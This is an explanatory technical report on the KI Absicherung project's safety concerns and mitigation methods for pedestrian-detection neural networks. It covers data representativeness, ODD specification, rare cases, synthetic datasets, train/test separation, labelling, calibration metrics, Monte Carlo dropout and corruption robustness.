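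An experiment in Nagel's report suggests why repeated training matters when testing a mitigation method. Valeo trained the same segmentation network four times with the same data and procedure, and the networks scored between 56.6 and 57.7 per cent on a measure of overlap between predicted and annotated areas. An ideal combination of the four, which uses the correct answer wherever at least one network has found it, scored 68.1 per cent, so the networks must have made substantially different mistakes. An engineer who trains one network with a mitigation method and one without it may see certain errors disappear, but retraining without the method might have removed them too.

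### Sorting about 80 methods

Hüger reports that the partners developed and evaluated about 80 mitigation methods, including adversarial training, active learning (which selects the most useful images for labelling) and several ways of estimating uncertainty. Nagel reports that, for the project's final release, developers had to enter their method in a shared catalogue and write a four-part description. The partners organised the methods in several ways.

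Hüger's diagram of the overall approach groups methods by whether they act on the data, the DNN, the tests or the architecture. "Architecture" here probably means the system around the network, such as monitors and redundant sensors, since the DNN has its own group. The diagram places this work beside an eight-stage life cycle: data specification and acquisition, preprocessing, model design, training, testing, post-processing, monitoring and maintenance.

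Sämann and colleagues had already listed methods by stage in a similar way, which exposed a gap under maintenance. They say they can recommend no method for teaching a network a new class of object without making it worse at the old ones. The Bosch table's entry at this point, "continuous learning and updating", describes a process for retraining and replacing the network but not a technique for protecting what the old network could do.

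Subproject 3 divided its work packages by how deeply a method intervenes in the network. Nagel explains the division by comparison with medicine, where a doctor may observe a patient from outside, take measurements on the body or operate:

- Module-changing methods alter the network or its training.
- Introspective methods examine what happens inside the network.
- External methods work from outside, for instance by analysing the data.
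- Aggregated methods combine methods from the other groups.

Nagel attributes this division to the complexity of the task and the different skills required. The division helped the project assign work to specialists in training, network analysis and data analysis. However, a safety engineer cannot use any of the three schemes to look up which methods address a given concern. Different schemes can also group the same method with quite different methods, as the next table shows. Its last column refers to the project's survey of methods by Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*.

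| Method | Stage in Sämann and colleagues | Type of intervention in Nagel | Chapter in Houben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps of the image regions behind a prediction | Testing, validation and verification | Introspective | Interpretability |
| Confidence calibration | Postprocessing | Introspective | Uncertainty |
| Using earlier video frames | Network design | Module-changing | Aggregation |
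| Searching for corner cases | Testing, validation and verification | External | Dataset optimization |

Some of these placements are debatable. Calibration changes the network's confidence values, so it could be called an intervention as well as an examination. Hüger notes that Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by running many random variations of a network, can be used during design or while the car is driving, so it has no single place in the life cycle.

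After the project, Schwalbe combined the schemes, classifying every method by which safety concern it should reduce, what it changes, and when engineers apply it. Methods used while building the network prevent the causes of errors, those used in verification find errors before release, and those used in operation catch errors as they happen. The Bosch table lacked this distinction. It lists both labelling guidelines and reliable confidence output against unrepresentative data, although the guidelines improve the dataset beforehand and the confidence output only limits the damage afterwards.

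### The project's survey of methods

The survey by Houben and colleagues is the broadest public account of the methods that the partners considered. It has 41 authors from 16 companies, universities and research institutes, and it reviews research from well beyond the project. Houben and colleagues call a method a "safety mechanism" if it addresses one or more safety concerns in a feasible way, and they use "safety metrics" for anything that measures how effective a mechanism is. Sämann and colleagues use the term more narrowly, only for metrics that use information from inside the network.

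Nine chapters cover dataset optimization, robust training, adversarial attacks, interpretability, uncertainty, aggregation, verification, architecture and model compression. The Lamarr Institute's *The path to secure AI*, a shorter account for general readers, has eight categories because it combines robust training and adversarial attacks. Most sections introduce a family of methods, review published results and point out what researchers have yet to try.

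The survey is organized by method, so a reader who starts from a safety concern has to search several chapters. Distributional shift, for example, comes up under outlier detection, domains and uncertainty. In their closing discussion, Houben and colleagues list the five insufficiencies from the Valeo and Volkswagen paper as the safety concerns, rather than the nine Bosch headings. In 2021 the project's partners were evidently still using more than one version of the list.

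The survey has no chapter on three of the Bosch concerns: labelling quality, the separation of test and training data, and metrics that ignore safety. The Bosch table lists only one approach for each. The survey probably omits them because it collects research on algorithms, whereas guidelines for annotators or for dividing a dataset are engineering practice, on which machine-learning researchers publish less. A developer who relied only on the survey would miss some of the easiest remedies on the list.

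Houben and colleagues also acknowledge gaps in the evidence. They write that researchers have not extensively studied outlier detection for object detection, the task in KI Absicherung. Work on active learning has been mostly academic, and it is unclear whether human annotators could use the proposed schemes in practice. Attempts to make networks both smaller and more robust have mostly used image classification and small datasets.

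### What a link in the table means

When the Bosch engineers pair a method with a concern, they claim there is a technical reason to expect that the method will reduce the concern, reveal it or limit its consequences. The pairings give a developer who has found a problem a place to start. They are expert judgements, and most of the 24 have an explanation that a reader can check.

A link in the table doesn't show how large the effect is. The objection that Willers and colleagues raised against the mapping by Adler and colleagues also applies to their own table. They say that the approaches differ greatly in maturity and complexity, but the table has no column for either. An effect measured on one network may also not carry over to another. Houben and colleagues cite a compression technique that made two older image-recognition networks 35 and 49 times smaller without loss of accuracy. It made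 an already compact network only about 10 times smaller.

Linking a concern to a metric and a method does not mean that applying the method is enough. In Valeo's work on confidence, engineers calibrated a segmentation network and, according to Nagel, lowered the expected calibration error from 1.9 to 1.1. But they had no outside standard for judging whether 1.1 was low enough, because they found no relevant reference values in the literature and could not compare their result with values from image classification, where the calculation differs.

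A good metric value can also hide a serious fault. The Lamarr Institute gives the example of a pedestrian detector that finds all women and no men. If it reports 50 per cent confidence every time, its confidence may be correct on average, so a metric based only on the average would not reveal the fault. Engineers would need to calculate the metric separately for different groups of pedestrians, and they would have to identify the relevant groups first.

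Under Schwalbe's conditions for valid evidence, a method of obtaining evidence must be appropriate in theory, known to work, and applicable and correctly applied. Claims about performance also need suitable metrics, representative test data and statistical significance. A link in the table supports the first condition, that the method is appropriate in theory. KI Absicherung's metrics and experiments addressed some of the others, one method and one network at a time.

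Abrecht and colleagues' 2023 revision of the Bosch list concentrated on the concerns and left mitigations to future work, so it did not fill in the missing effects. Willers and colleagues had already explained that the last step, deciding when a concern is sufficiently mitigated, would be difficult because engineers often cannot derive a safe threshold for a metric by analysis. They wanted standards committees to collect experience and agree on thresholds.

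## What are the data-related concerns, and what was proposed against them?

Six of the twelve entries in the project's list concern data. They cover how engineers describe the streets a detector must handle, how they collect, label and divide the images, and what happens when the streets change after release. KI Absicherung spent much of its effort on these problems, and its partners encountered several of them in their own dataset.

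### Unrepresentative data

If developers record nearly all their images on dry mornings, few will show people under umbrellas, and the network may not learn to detect them. Willers and colleagues also mention gaps that are harder to notice. The same pedestrian appears at a different size and place in the image if the camera sits higher in another model of car, or at a slightly different angle because of manufacturing tolerances.

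Valeo measured a large gap of this kind for lidar. The project's own lidar data were not ready, so the engineers used a public dataset from a car with one lidar on the roof and two at bumper height. They mapped all the laser points on pedestrians into a common coordinate system to remove differences in position, rotation and size. Nagel reports that the roof sensor covered the upper body much more densely than the legs, while the bumper sensors covered the whole body. Many public datasets use a roof lidar, but car makers prefer to put the sensor in the bumper. For a detector trained on roof data, pedestrians recorded from the bumper would therefore have an unfamiliar shape, even if the people and streets were the same.

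This is why a list of weather conditions, clothes and poses cannot guarantee representative data. Let s be a description of a scene, such as "adult, dark coat, walking, rain, dusk", and let x be the pixel values of an image. The distribution of images is then

p(x) = Σ p(x | s) · p(s), summed over all descriptions s

When engineers specify how many rainy scenes or dark coats a dataset must contain, they control p(s), the distribution of scene descriptions, but not p(x | s), the distribution of images that can occur for a given description. These images differ in exposure, sensor noise, reflections on the wet road, the texture of the coat and many other details. A team could match p(s) exactly and still record a narrow selection of images for each description, for example by using a single camera. Because the network learns from the pixels, it would learn only from that narrow selection.

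Willers and colleagues accept that engineers have to start from descriptions, because nobody can reason directly about a distribution over millions of pixel values. Such descriptions can miss problems in the data. Nagel's report mentions an extreme case in which the pedestrians in the training data wear yellow and nothing else is yellow. Checking ages, poses and weather would not reveal the problem, yet a network could do well on this dataset by detecting yellow.

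### Acquiring data in two steps

The data acquisition strategy in the Bosch paper has two steps. Engineers first specify what the dataset will contain and how they will collect and select the data. They identify the important factors in the operational design domain (ODD), add sensor mounting tolerances and foreseeable changes such as sensor ageing, and then check whether and how often the specified variations occur in the recordings. In the second step, they analyse the raw data for images that the first step missed. For this, Willers and colleagues suggest a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into short codes. Engineers could systematically sample the space of these codes instead of relying on human descriptions alone.

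A natural metric for the first step is the difference between how often a factor occurs in the dataset and on the road. Valeo built its argument for training data on this comparison and later generalised it into a reusable GSN pattern. The comparison requires the true frequencies, which may be hard to obtain for, say, people pushing prams at night. It also treats each factor separately, so a dataset could contain the right shares of night scenes and rain but no rainy nights.

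For the second step, the project's evidence is discouraging. Valeo tested a variational autoencoder from Bosch that was meant to warn a car about unfamiliar images. The engineers trained it on dawn scenes from Synthia, a public set of synthetic driving videos, then gave it scenes with rain, autumn and winter nights. Neither the reconstruction error nor several measures of distance separated the new conditions from dawn. A visual check of about 50 further images found no connection between reconstruction error and the quality of a segmentation network's output. The test covered only one autoencoder, used as a monitor, and a better one might work. But if rainy nights and clear dawns receive similar codes, an engineer who searches the codes for gaps in a dataset is unlikely to notice that rainy nights are missing.

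Valeo used Synthia because the project's own dataset raised the same concern at the time, as its images did not vary enough in weather and light.

More varied data also make the network's task harder. In another experiment on Synthia, Valeo trained two kinds of segmentation network on data from all seven conditions: dawn, fog, night, spring, summer, sunset and winter. It then fine-tuned a specialist copy of each network for every condition and, for a fair comparison, a generalist copy on all seven. For both kinds of network, the specialists generally did better than the generalist in their own condition. One generalist labelled large parts of a snow-covered pavement as road markings, a mistake the winter specialist did not make. A car could carry several specialists, but it would need a reliable way to tell which condition it was in, and the autoencoder had failed at a similar task.

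### Inadequate specification of the ODD

A dataset can match its specification perfectly and still be inadequate if the specification leaves something out. If the engineers forget people on electric scooters, for example, every frequency check will still pass because scooter riders are not among the categories being counted. The Bosch table has no row for this problem, and the closest approach is the first step of the acquisition strategy.

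The project's main response was its ontology of the pedestrian scene. The partners began with existing material, including a six-layer model of traffic scenes from the earlier research project Pegasus, file formats for roads and traffic scenarios, and the test scenarios of the car-safety programme NCAP, which are based mainly on accident statistics. They assessed 19 candidate street layouts and chose two for the next batch of synthetic data. They then divided the scene into dimensions, such as the properties of a pedestrian or a light source, and recorded them in a structured model. Valeo first drafted an ontology from the top down, but the final version was built from the bottom up. Bosch wrote software that converted the structured model into ten smaller ontologies, and Valeo merged them.

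Herrmann, Witt and colleagues present this work in *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications*, and describe a detailed account of the input domain as the basis of a robust safety strategy. Valeo also wrote a tool called Assonto that turned the ontology into an entry form for the 3D models in the synthetic scenes. Engineers could look up any model's properties by its identifier, for example to find out what a figure was wearing if a detector kept missing it.

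The partners also tried to record how properties depend on one another, using the probability that a pedestrian wears sunglasses as an example. A generator that assigns sunglasses at random will do so as often at midnight as at noon, so a complete list of properties is not enough to produce a realistic street.

Reviewers can read an ontology and spot omissions more easily, but they cannot use it to prove that nothing is missing. One practical measure of omissions would be the share of field recordings that annotators cannot fully describe with the ontology's vocabulary. The project partners made a similar comparison when they examined the first synthetic images and asked, among other things, for more variation in where the pedestrians stood.

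Newer approaches allow for such revisions from the start. The Fraunhofer IKS white paper *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* presents a detector that stops a robot arm when a worker comes near. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues argue that the training data act as the specification of a learned function, and that the ODD can replace the specification nobody can write. Each entry in their ODD gives limits and assumptions, such as a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. They extend the ODD when a failure shows that a factor they had dismissed is relevant. This follows the development cycle in ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI safety in road vehicles.

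Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, writes that developers cannot make sure their datasets stay within the intended ODD. A developer can write a careful ODD and revise it often, yet still be unable to tell which images cover which entry. This complaint is stronger than Rabe's broader one that the standards do not define requirements for machine learning, which is too sweeping now that ISO/PAS 8800 exists.

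### Rare critical situations

Some situations are missing from a dataset simply because they hardly ever happen. Suppose a man is lying on the road beside a toppled cargo bike at dusk, and such a scene has a probability of one in a million in each independent frame. The probability that a million frames contain no example is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

So a team that collects a million frames has a 37 per cent chance of never recording the scene. Collecting about three million frames would reduce this to 5 per cent, but the team could expect only three examples, far too few to estimate how often the detector misses the man.

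Real driving is more likely to miss a rare scene, because video frames are not independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces a million in a little over nine hours. A scene that lasts three seconds fills 90 frames in a row, so if it makes up one millionth of all frames, it happens only once in every 90 million. The chance that nine hours of driving will miss it then rises to about 99 per cent.

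Willers and colleagues point out a statistical problem with the obvious remedy, which is to stage or simulate the scene and add it to the test set. Hand-picked images violate the condition that the training images, the test images and the images the car will encounter are "independent and identically distributed", meaning separate draws from the same distribution. A test result only carries over to the road if this condition holds.

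Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in ordinary scenes and 50 per cent in the rare one, so that its true average miss rate is 2.00005 per cent. If engineers test it on 10,000 pedestrians in ordinary scenes and 500 in the rare scene, they can expect 200 misses in the first group and 250 in the second, or about 4.3 per cent overall. That is more than twice the true average, but the 250 misses are very useful because they reveal a weakness in the rare scene that the true average hides almost completely. The engineers should therefore report the two results separately. They could also weight them by how often each kind of scene occurs, but for rare scenes this frequency is usually unknown.

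Adding extra copies of a rare scene to the training data increases its weight in the loss at the expense of ordinary scenes. Valeo's team had planned to argue separately that the training set was balanced and that it was complete, but found that it could not keep the two arguments separate. According to Nagel, how to weigh overall performance against performance on rare cases was still an open question at the end of 2020.

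Staging also covers only the scenes that look unusual to people. Willers and colleagues think it is hardly possible to identify in advance which situations are rare and critical for the network.

### Targeted tests, random tests and error analysis

For this reason the Bosch paper recommends two kinds of test. Targeted tests deal with difficulties that engineers know or can predict. Test cases can come from HAZOP, an established method in which engineers go through a system part by part and ask what would happen if something were missing, excessive or reversed. Willers and colleagues refer to a catalogue of critical situations for computer vision that other researchers compiled this way. They also mention search-based testing, in which software varies the conditions step by step to find which factors, or combinations of them, make the detector fail.

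Random field tests look for problems nobody has predicted. Engineers must collect the images according to the acquisition strategy rather than pick interesting scenes. Willers and colleagues argue that unknown problems can only be found by chance, and that no amount of driving will cover the whole problem. A safety argument therefore needs targeted tests to measure the miss rate in a particular situation, and random tests to measure the average miss rate and find unforeseen problems.

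During development, engineers also use metadata, the extra information stored with each image, to analyse the errors. If 40 of 50 misses occur on wet roads, for example, the team knows to record more wet-road scenes.

Valeo developed a version of this that automatically finds suspicious scenes before anyone has labelled them. It compares the outputs of camera and lidar networks and treats disagreements as possible corner cases. Valeo then collected metadata on the road (its type, speed limit and number of lanes) and on the scene (light, weather, and the type and position of objects). Nagel explains that if the cases cluster at certain speeds, motion blur may be the cause, and the team should make more recordings at those speeds. The method cannot find a pedestrian whom both sensors miss. The work package did not cover labelling, retraining or renewed analysis, so Valeo did not show in that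 work package that new recordings would remove the weaknesses it found.

Hagn, a researcher at Intel, went further in a doctoral dissertation at Kiel University by identifying factors that make pedestrians hard to see and giving the affected examples more weight during training. This improved the detection of real pedestrians. The dissertation also describes a classifier that predicts whether a person in an image ought to be detectable. When the classifier and the detector disagree, the detector may be at fault. This helps engineers distinguish people the network should have found from those hardly any camera could pick out.

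Finding the right images for a test is still difficult. Rigoll's dissertation, examined at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in October 2025, attributes this to how large automotive datasets have become. A company may own a recording of the exact scene it needs but have no quick way to find it.

### Can synthetic images stand in for real ones?

Simulation makes it unnecessary to wait for a rare scene or search an archive for one. Stauner and colleagues designed some scenarios in SynPeDS, the project's synthetic dataset, to cover conditions that are relevant to safety or make detection harder. They do not claim that the dataset is complete or free of bias.

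Intel, a project partner, built a second dataset with its own tools. *VALERIE22* (Grau and Hagn, 2023) describes the process. Software generates a street, including the width of the road and the type of buildings, and fills it with cars, plants and pedestrians from a catalogue, at a chosen density. It can then vary the scene before each image, for instance by changing the time of day and with it the position of the sun. For each person, the dataset records the distance and angle to the camera and how much of the body is hidden.

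To test whether such images are useful for real streets, Grau and Hagn trained the same type of segmentation network on four synthetic datasets: VALERIE22, SynPeDS, GTAV (taken from a video game) and Synscapes. They ran each network on five sets of real images and measured mean intersection over union. This score is the area where prediction and annotation overlap divided by the total area they cover, calculated for each class and averaged over 11 classes.

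| Real test images | Where they come from | Result for the network trained on VALERIE22 |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | European cities by day | Best of the four |
| BDD100K | North America, varied weather | Best of the four |
| India Driving Dataset | India | Best of the four |
| A2D2 | Germany | Just behind SynPeDS |
| Mapillary Vistas | Worldwide, mainly North America | Close to GTAV, well ahead of Synscapes |

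Grau and Hagn were surprised that VALERIE22 beat SynPeDS on Cityscapes, because SynPeDS was designed to resemble that dataset. One possible explanation is their camera simulation, which added noise, blur, colour fringes and automatic exposure to the finished images, adjusted to match the Cityscapes camera. They report that this narrowed the gap between synthetic and real data. The simulation changes nothing in the scene, so the gain supports the point that two datasets can match in every description and still differ in their pixels. Matching the Cityscapes camera also gave VALERIE22 an advantage on that dataset in particular.

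A synthetic dataset of 100,000 images may also contain far less variety than its size suggests. Real streets are full of people who appear only once, but detailed 3D models are expensive, so a synthetic dataset reuses the same figures in new arrangements. Grau and Hagn warn that a detector trained on too few figures will recognise those figures and fail on other people.

This comparison is good evidence about training, but it leaves two gaps. It ranks synthetic datasets only against one another, so it does not show how much worse they are than real training data. A safety argument that relies on simulated tests also needs evidence that a detector which misses a simulated child behind a van would miss a real one, and that a detector which passes in simulation would pass on the road. Willers and colleagues call this a "highly non-trivial problem", because images that look realistic to people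 may still differ from real ones in their pixels. A team could study it by staging the same scenes on a test track and in the simulator and comparing the errors one by one.

### Poor separation of training and test data

All these tests rely on the network not having been trained on the test images or near copies of them. This condition is easy to break with video. If frames are assigned at random, 80 per cent to training and 20 per cent to testing, a test frame from the middle of a recording has a 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent, chance that at least one of its two neighbours is in the training set. At 30 frames a second, a pedestrian on a crossing moves only about five centimetres between neighbouring frames. The network can therefore score well by memorising that pedestrian, and its score is little evidence of how it will perform on others.

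Willers and colleagues propose recording test images on different days and in different places from the training images, keeping consecutive video frames in the same set, and having someone review whether the team followed these rules. Synthetic data probably need another rule, because splitting the data by street doesn't prevent the same 3D human figures from appearing in both sets.

A team can also spoil a clean test set by using it too often. Developers tend to keep training until the network reaches its target on the test images, which adapts the network to those images. Even picking the best of several versions inflates the result. Valeo's four identical training runs differed by about one percentage point, so a developer who reports only the highest score gains up to a point through luck. Willers and colleagues say that the set for the final evaluation must remain unseen until then.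 This conflicts with the advice to study test errors closely, so a team needs one set for learning from errors and another for the final evaluation. Engineers can easily measure the damage by recording new images in new places and checking how far the score drops.

KI Absicherung divided each delivery of synthetic data into training, validation and test images so that partners could compare their networks. In mid-2021 the project planned to keep the fifth delivery purely for testing, so the partners put most of the fourth into training. A year later Valeo trained its final camera-and-lidar detector on data from the third, fourth and fifth deliveries, using the official division, so the fifth had apparently not remained a pure test set. In the project's last six months, Valeo also compiled the partners' best practices as the basis for a guideline on dividing data.

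### Poor labels

Engineers use labels both to train a detector and to test it, so labeling errors affect both steps. If annotators regularly overlook people sitting at bus stops, the network learns to treat them as background. When it then ignores them in the test, its score does not drop, because the test labels omit them too. A network that did find them would even score lower, because those detections would count as false alarms. The error becomes visible only when someone checks the labels themselves, for example by having a second person annotate a sample and counting the disagreements.

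Valeo found that three-dimensional boxes in the project's synthetic data had the wrong rotation and alignment, even though the software places every figure itself and so should label it correctly. The boxes of static objects could be repaired, but engineers had to remove those of moving objects before training. Nagel reports that the faults hurt the detector's performance and delayed its release, and that they would also have distorted its evaluation. Two companies produced the images, and neither their data nor their labels were fully compatible, although the partners had agreed on a common format in November 2019. The project wrote scripts to correct the files but could not fix some problems in an early delivery. A software fault can affect every image, unlike the scattered mistakes of a tired human annotator, but this also makes it easier to correct once someone has noticed it.

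The method paired with this concern is labelling guidelines, which must suit the task and be justified. The guidelines also request extra annotations, such as the weather, which let engineers count how often each condition occurs. If these annotations are wrong, the frequency checks in the acquisition strategy will be wrong too, so Schwalbe has good reason to include missing or incorrect "meta-labels" here.

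Labelling guidelines also have to specify which people to label. Valeo removed the bounding boxes of occluded pedestrians from the training data for its camera-and-lidar detector. Developers often do this because a box around a mostly hidden person contains little to learn from. But a child stepping out from behind a van is partly hidden when braking would help most, so developers should treat the occlusion cut-off as a safety decision and document the reason for it.

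### Change over time

Even a perfect dataset can become outdated, for example if a city fills with delivery robots or rental scooters within a year. Willers and colleagues stress that such changes would also affect a flawless network, so tests before release cannot solve the problem. The manufacturer can measure the effect most directly by comparing the miss rate on a small, freshly labelled sample from the field with the rate at release. Where the network's confidence scores are reliable, low confidence can give an earlier and cheaper warning.

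The Bosch table's other approach to this concern is continuous updating. The car selects useful images for retraining in a data centre, and the manufacturer installs the new version over the air or in a workshop. Willers and colleagues prefer this to letting the network learn while the car is driving, because a car has little computing power for checking what the network has just learned and nobody is there to supply correct labels.

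Offline retraining still leaves two problems. If the car selects only images on which the network is uncertain, it will not send those of pedestrians the network confidently missed, so manufacturers also need a random sample from the field. Retraining can also introduce new mistakes. Valeo's repeated training runs produced networks with substantially different mistakes although the data were the same, so an update that trains the detector to recognise delivery robots may also cause it to miss a pedestrian the old version detected. The manufacturer therefore has to repeat the earlier tests with every update, and each repetition makes the test set a little less reliable as independent evidence.

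## What are the concerns about network behaviour, and what was proposed against them?

Five entries in the project's list concern the network's behaviour: unreliable confidence, brittleness, incomprehensible behaviour, insufficient plausibility and lack of efficiency. Even a team that collects, labels and divides its images well can end up with a detector that assigns high confidence to its mistakes or misses a pedestrian because of a little noise. Some remedies help with several of these concerns at once, while others reduce one but worsen another, usually by using more computing time.

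### Unreliable confidence

Willers and colleagues give two reasons why a network will sometimes be unable to predict accurately. The training data may have contained too few similar images, or the image may lack the necessary information, for example because of motion blur. In both cases the network should report low confidence.

Training tends to push confidence up, because raising the probability of the right answer lowers the loss even after the network classifies a training image correctly. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99, for example, cuts that image's loss, −log p, from 0.105 to 0.010. Confidence can also be too high on images unlike the training data. In networks built from rectified linear units, a very common component, the raw scores can keep growing as the input moves away from familiar data. Raw scores of 2 and 1 for two classes give the first a softmax probability of 0.73. If both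 scores grow tenfold, to 20 and 10, the probability rises to 0.99995, even though the input is less like the training data.

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches accuracy: of all detections with confidence 0.8, about 80 per cent should be correct. To measure this, engineers sort the n detections from a test set into bins by confidence. For each bin b, which holds n_b detections, they compare the share of correct detections, acc(b), with the mean confidence, conf(b). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the gaps, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap:

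ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|, summed over all bins

MCE = the largest value of |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Willers and colleagues warn that the number of bins strongly influences both. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians:

| Bin | Detections | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 600 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Low confidence | 400 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
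| All in one bin | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

With two bins, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10. With one bin it is 0.02, because the overconfidence in the first group and the underconfidence in the second nearly cancel out. The detector is equally unreliable in both calculations. In the high-confidence group, 90 of the 600 boxes are wrong, but the stated confidence implies that only 30 would be.

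Too many bins also distort the result. If each bin holds a single detection, the accuracy in each bin can only be 0 or 1. A perfectly calibrated detector that always reports 0.7 would then have an expected ECE of 0.42. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) put 100 predictions in each bin, while other researchers use 15 bins of equal width. Readers therefore cannot directly compare two published calibration errors without knowing the binning.

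Both metrics also leave out pedestrians the detector misses. If it draws no box around a person, there is no confidence value to put in a bin, so the ECE can be low even if the detector misses many pedestrians.

The simplest correction that Sämann and colleagues recommend is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all raw scores by one number, T, before the softmax, and choose T on labelled images that the network did not train on:

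p(class k | x) = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

A T above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction without changing the predicted class. This suits a network that is overconfident throughout. In the example above, it would improve the calibration of the 600 high-confidence detections but worsen that of the other 400, whose confidence is already too low.

### Monte Carlo dropout

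Hüger presents Monte Carlo dropout as the project's example of a method against unreliable confidence. It works as follows:

1. Engineers train the network with dropout, which switches off a random share of its neurons at each training step. This keeps the network from depending too heavily on a few of them.
2. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. Here they leave it on.
3. The network processes the same image T times (T is now the number of passes). Each pass switches off a different random selection of neurons, which gives T slightly different networks with weights w₁ to w_T.
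4. The average of the T outputs is the prediction: p(y | x) ≈ (1/T) · Σ p(y | x, w_t).
5. The spread of the outputs indicates how uncertain the network is.

The spread adds information that a single probability lacks. Suppose five passes give one blurred shape a pedestrian probability of 0.5 every time, and give another shape 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. Both average 0.5. The variants consistently score the first shape as ambiguous, but their scores for the second have a standard deviation of 0.32, which suggests that training did not determine how to classify such a shape. A box that appears in only 6 of 20 passes may also indicate a missed pedestrian, so it is a reason for caution even if a single ordinary pass would have shown nothing.

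However, all the variants come from one training run on one dataset. If annotators regularly overlooked people at bus stops, every variant may miss them with high confidence. An ensemble of separately trained networks is more varied, especially if the networks differ in design, data or sensor, but it takes more computation to train and run.

Good calibration on ordinary images also does not reliably indicate good calibration in bad conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. With standard training, the average calibration error was 5.7 per cent on clean images and 23.0 per cent on corrupted ones. They also cite research showing that Bayesian networks, a family that includes Monte Carlo dropout, perform poorly when the data change. Engineers therefore need to measure calibration separately for fog, night and other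 difficult conditions, where the car depends on it most.

### Brittleness under natural disturbances

A small change to an image can greatly change a network's output. Feifel's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Oldenburg, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, shows a street scene before and after adding "salt and pepper" noise, which turns scattered pixels white or black. With the noise added, a modern detector no longer finds the pedestrian directly in front of the car, although a person can still see the pedestrian easily.

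Noise like this belongs to the natural disturbances, along with rain drops, dirt on the lens and data lost between camera and computer. They arise without regard to the network. An attacker, by contrast, looks for the change that does the most damage. Tests for the two therefore measure different quantities:

- natural disturbance: the average loss over the disturbances that occur on the road
- deliberate attack: the highest loss that any change within the attacker's reach can cause

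A detector that fails on one noise pattern in a billion would do very well on the first measure and fail the second.

For natural disturbances, the project's metric was performance under corruption. The best-known benchmark takes a set of test images and applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion, each at five strengths. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a result for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories: the error rate of modern networks rose from 22 per cent on the clean images to 64 per cent on the disturbed ones. To average over the types, researchers divide a network's errors on each by those of AlexNet, an older network. For disturbance c at strength s, with error rate E:

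corruption error(c) = Σ E(c, s) / Σ E_AlexNet(c, s), summed over the five strengths

A mean corruption error of 80 therefore means that the network makes about 80 per cent as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets 80 per cent of images wrong. A pedestrian detection project would use the miss rate instead and choose disturbances that suit its operational design domain (ODD).

The obvious remedy is to train on foggy and noisy images, but networks tend to memorise the particular disturbances and gain little against others. AugMix is meant to avoid this:

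1. Choose one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels, and apply them in sequence.
2. Do this three times, starting from the original each time.
3. Blend the three results with random weights, then blend that mixture with the original, so that the picture stays recognisable.
4. Produce a second mixture in the same way.
5. Train the network to classify the original correctly and to give similar answers for all three versions.

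The last step adds a term to the loss:

loss = −log p_orig(y) + λ · JS(p_orig, p_mix1, p_mix2)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the three predicted distributions are identical and grows as they move apart, and λ sets its weight. Hendrycks and colleagues removed from training every operation that overlapped with the test disturbances, such as brightness and contrast changes, so those disturbances appeared only in the test.

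| Measurement | Standard training | AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, error on clean images | 23.9% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, mean corruption error (AlexNet = 100) | 80.6 | 68.4 |
| ImageNet, corruption error for snow | 86 | 75 |
| ImageNet, corruption error for fog | 75 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10, error on disturbed images | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error on disturbed images | 23.0% | 8.5% |

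These are strong results, because robustness improved on disturbances the networks had not seen, and accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures rose slightly. AugMix also made confidence more reliable, which helped with the previous concern. In one network, random variety alone cut the CIFAR-10 error on disturbed images from 26.9 to 17.0 per cent, and blending and the agreement term cut it further to 11.2 per cent.

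However, the gains for fog and snow, which cars encounter, were smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The experiments all involved classifying whole images, whereas a detector must also locate people. If AugMix blends an image with a shifted copy, the same pedestrian appears in two places but the annotation gives only one box. Developers would have to restrict or adapt such operations, so the published numbers do not carry over directly to pedestrian detection.

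### Flicker between video frames

Schwalbe counts a lack of temporal stability as brittleness. Single-frame detectors, the kind KI Absicherung focuses on, are particularly prone to this problem because they do not use information from the previous frame.

Hendrycks and colleagues measure a similar effect with the flip probability, which is how often the prediction changes from one video frame to the next. Each test video starts from one picture and gradually alters it, for instance by brightening it. On CIFAR-10, AugMix reduced the average flip probability from 4.3 to 1.6 per cent. On ImageNet, where the score is again relative to AlexNet, it fell from 57.2 to 37.4.

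The flip rate alone can be misleading about safety. If 1 marks a frame in which the detector finds a pedestrian and 0 marks a miss, the sequence 1101110111 contains two misses and four flips in nine pairs of consecutive frames, a flip rate of 44 per cent. The sequence 1111111100 also has two misses but only one flip, a rate of 11 per cent. Yet a tracker, software that follows objects from frame to frame, could bridge the isolated gaps in the first sequence more easily than the gap at the end of the second, which may continue. A detector that never finds the pedestrian has a flip rate of zero. Engineers therefore have to read the flip rate together with the miss rate.

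Schwalbe lists temporal consistency both as a training goal, which penalises a network for inconsistent output across frames, and as a check while the car is driving. The check needs no labels, since it only compares outputs with one another. But it has to allow for real changes, such as a person disappearing behind a van, and it cannot detect a pedestrian the network misses in every frame.

### Deliberate attacks and the Wiener filter

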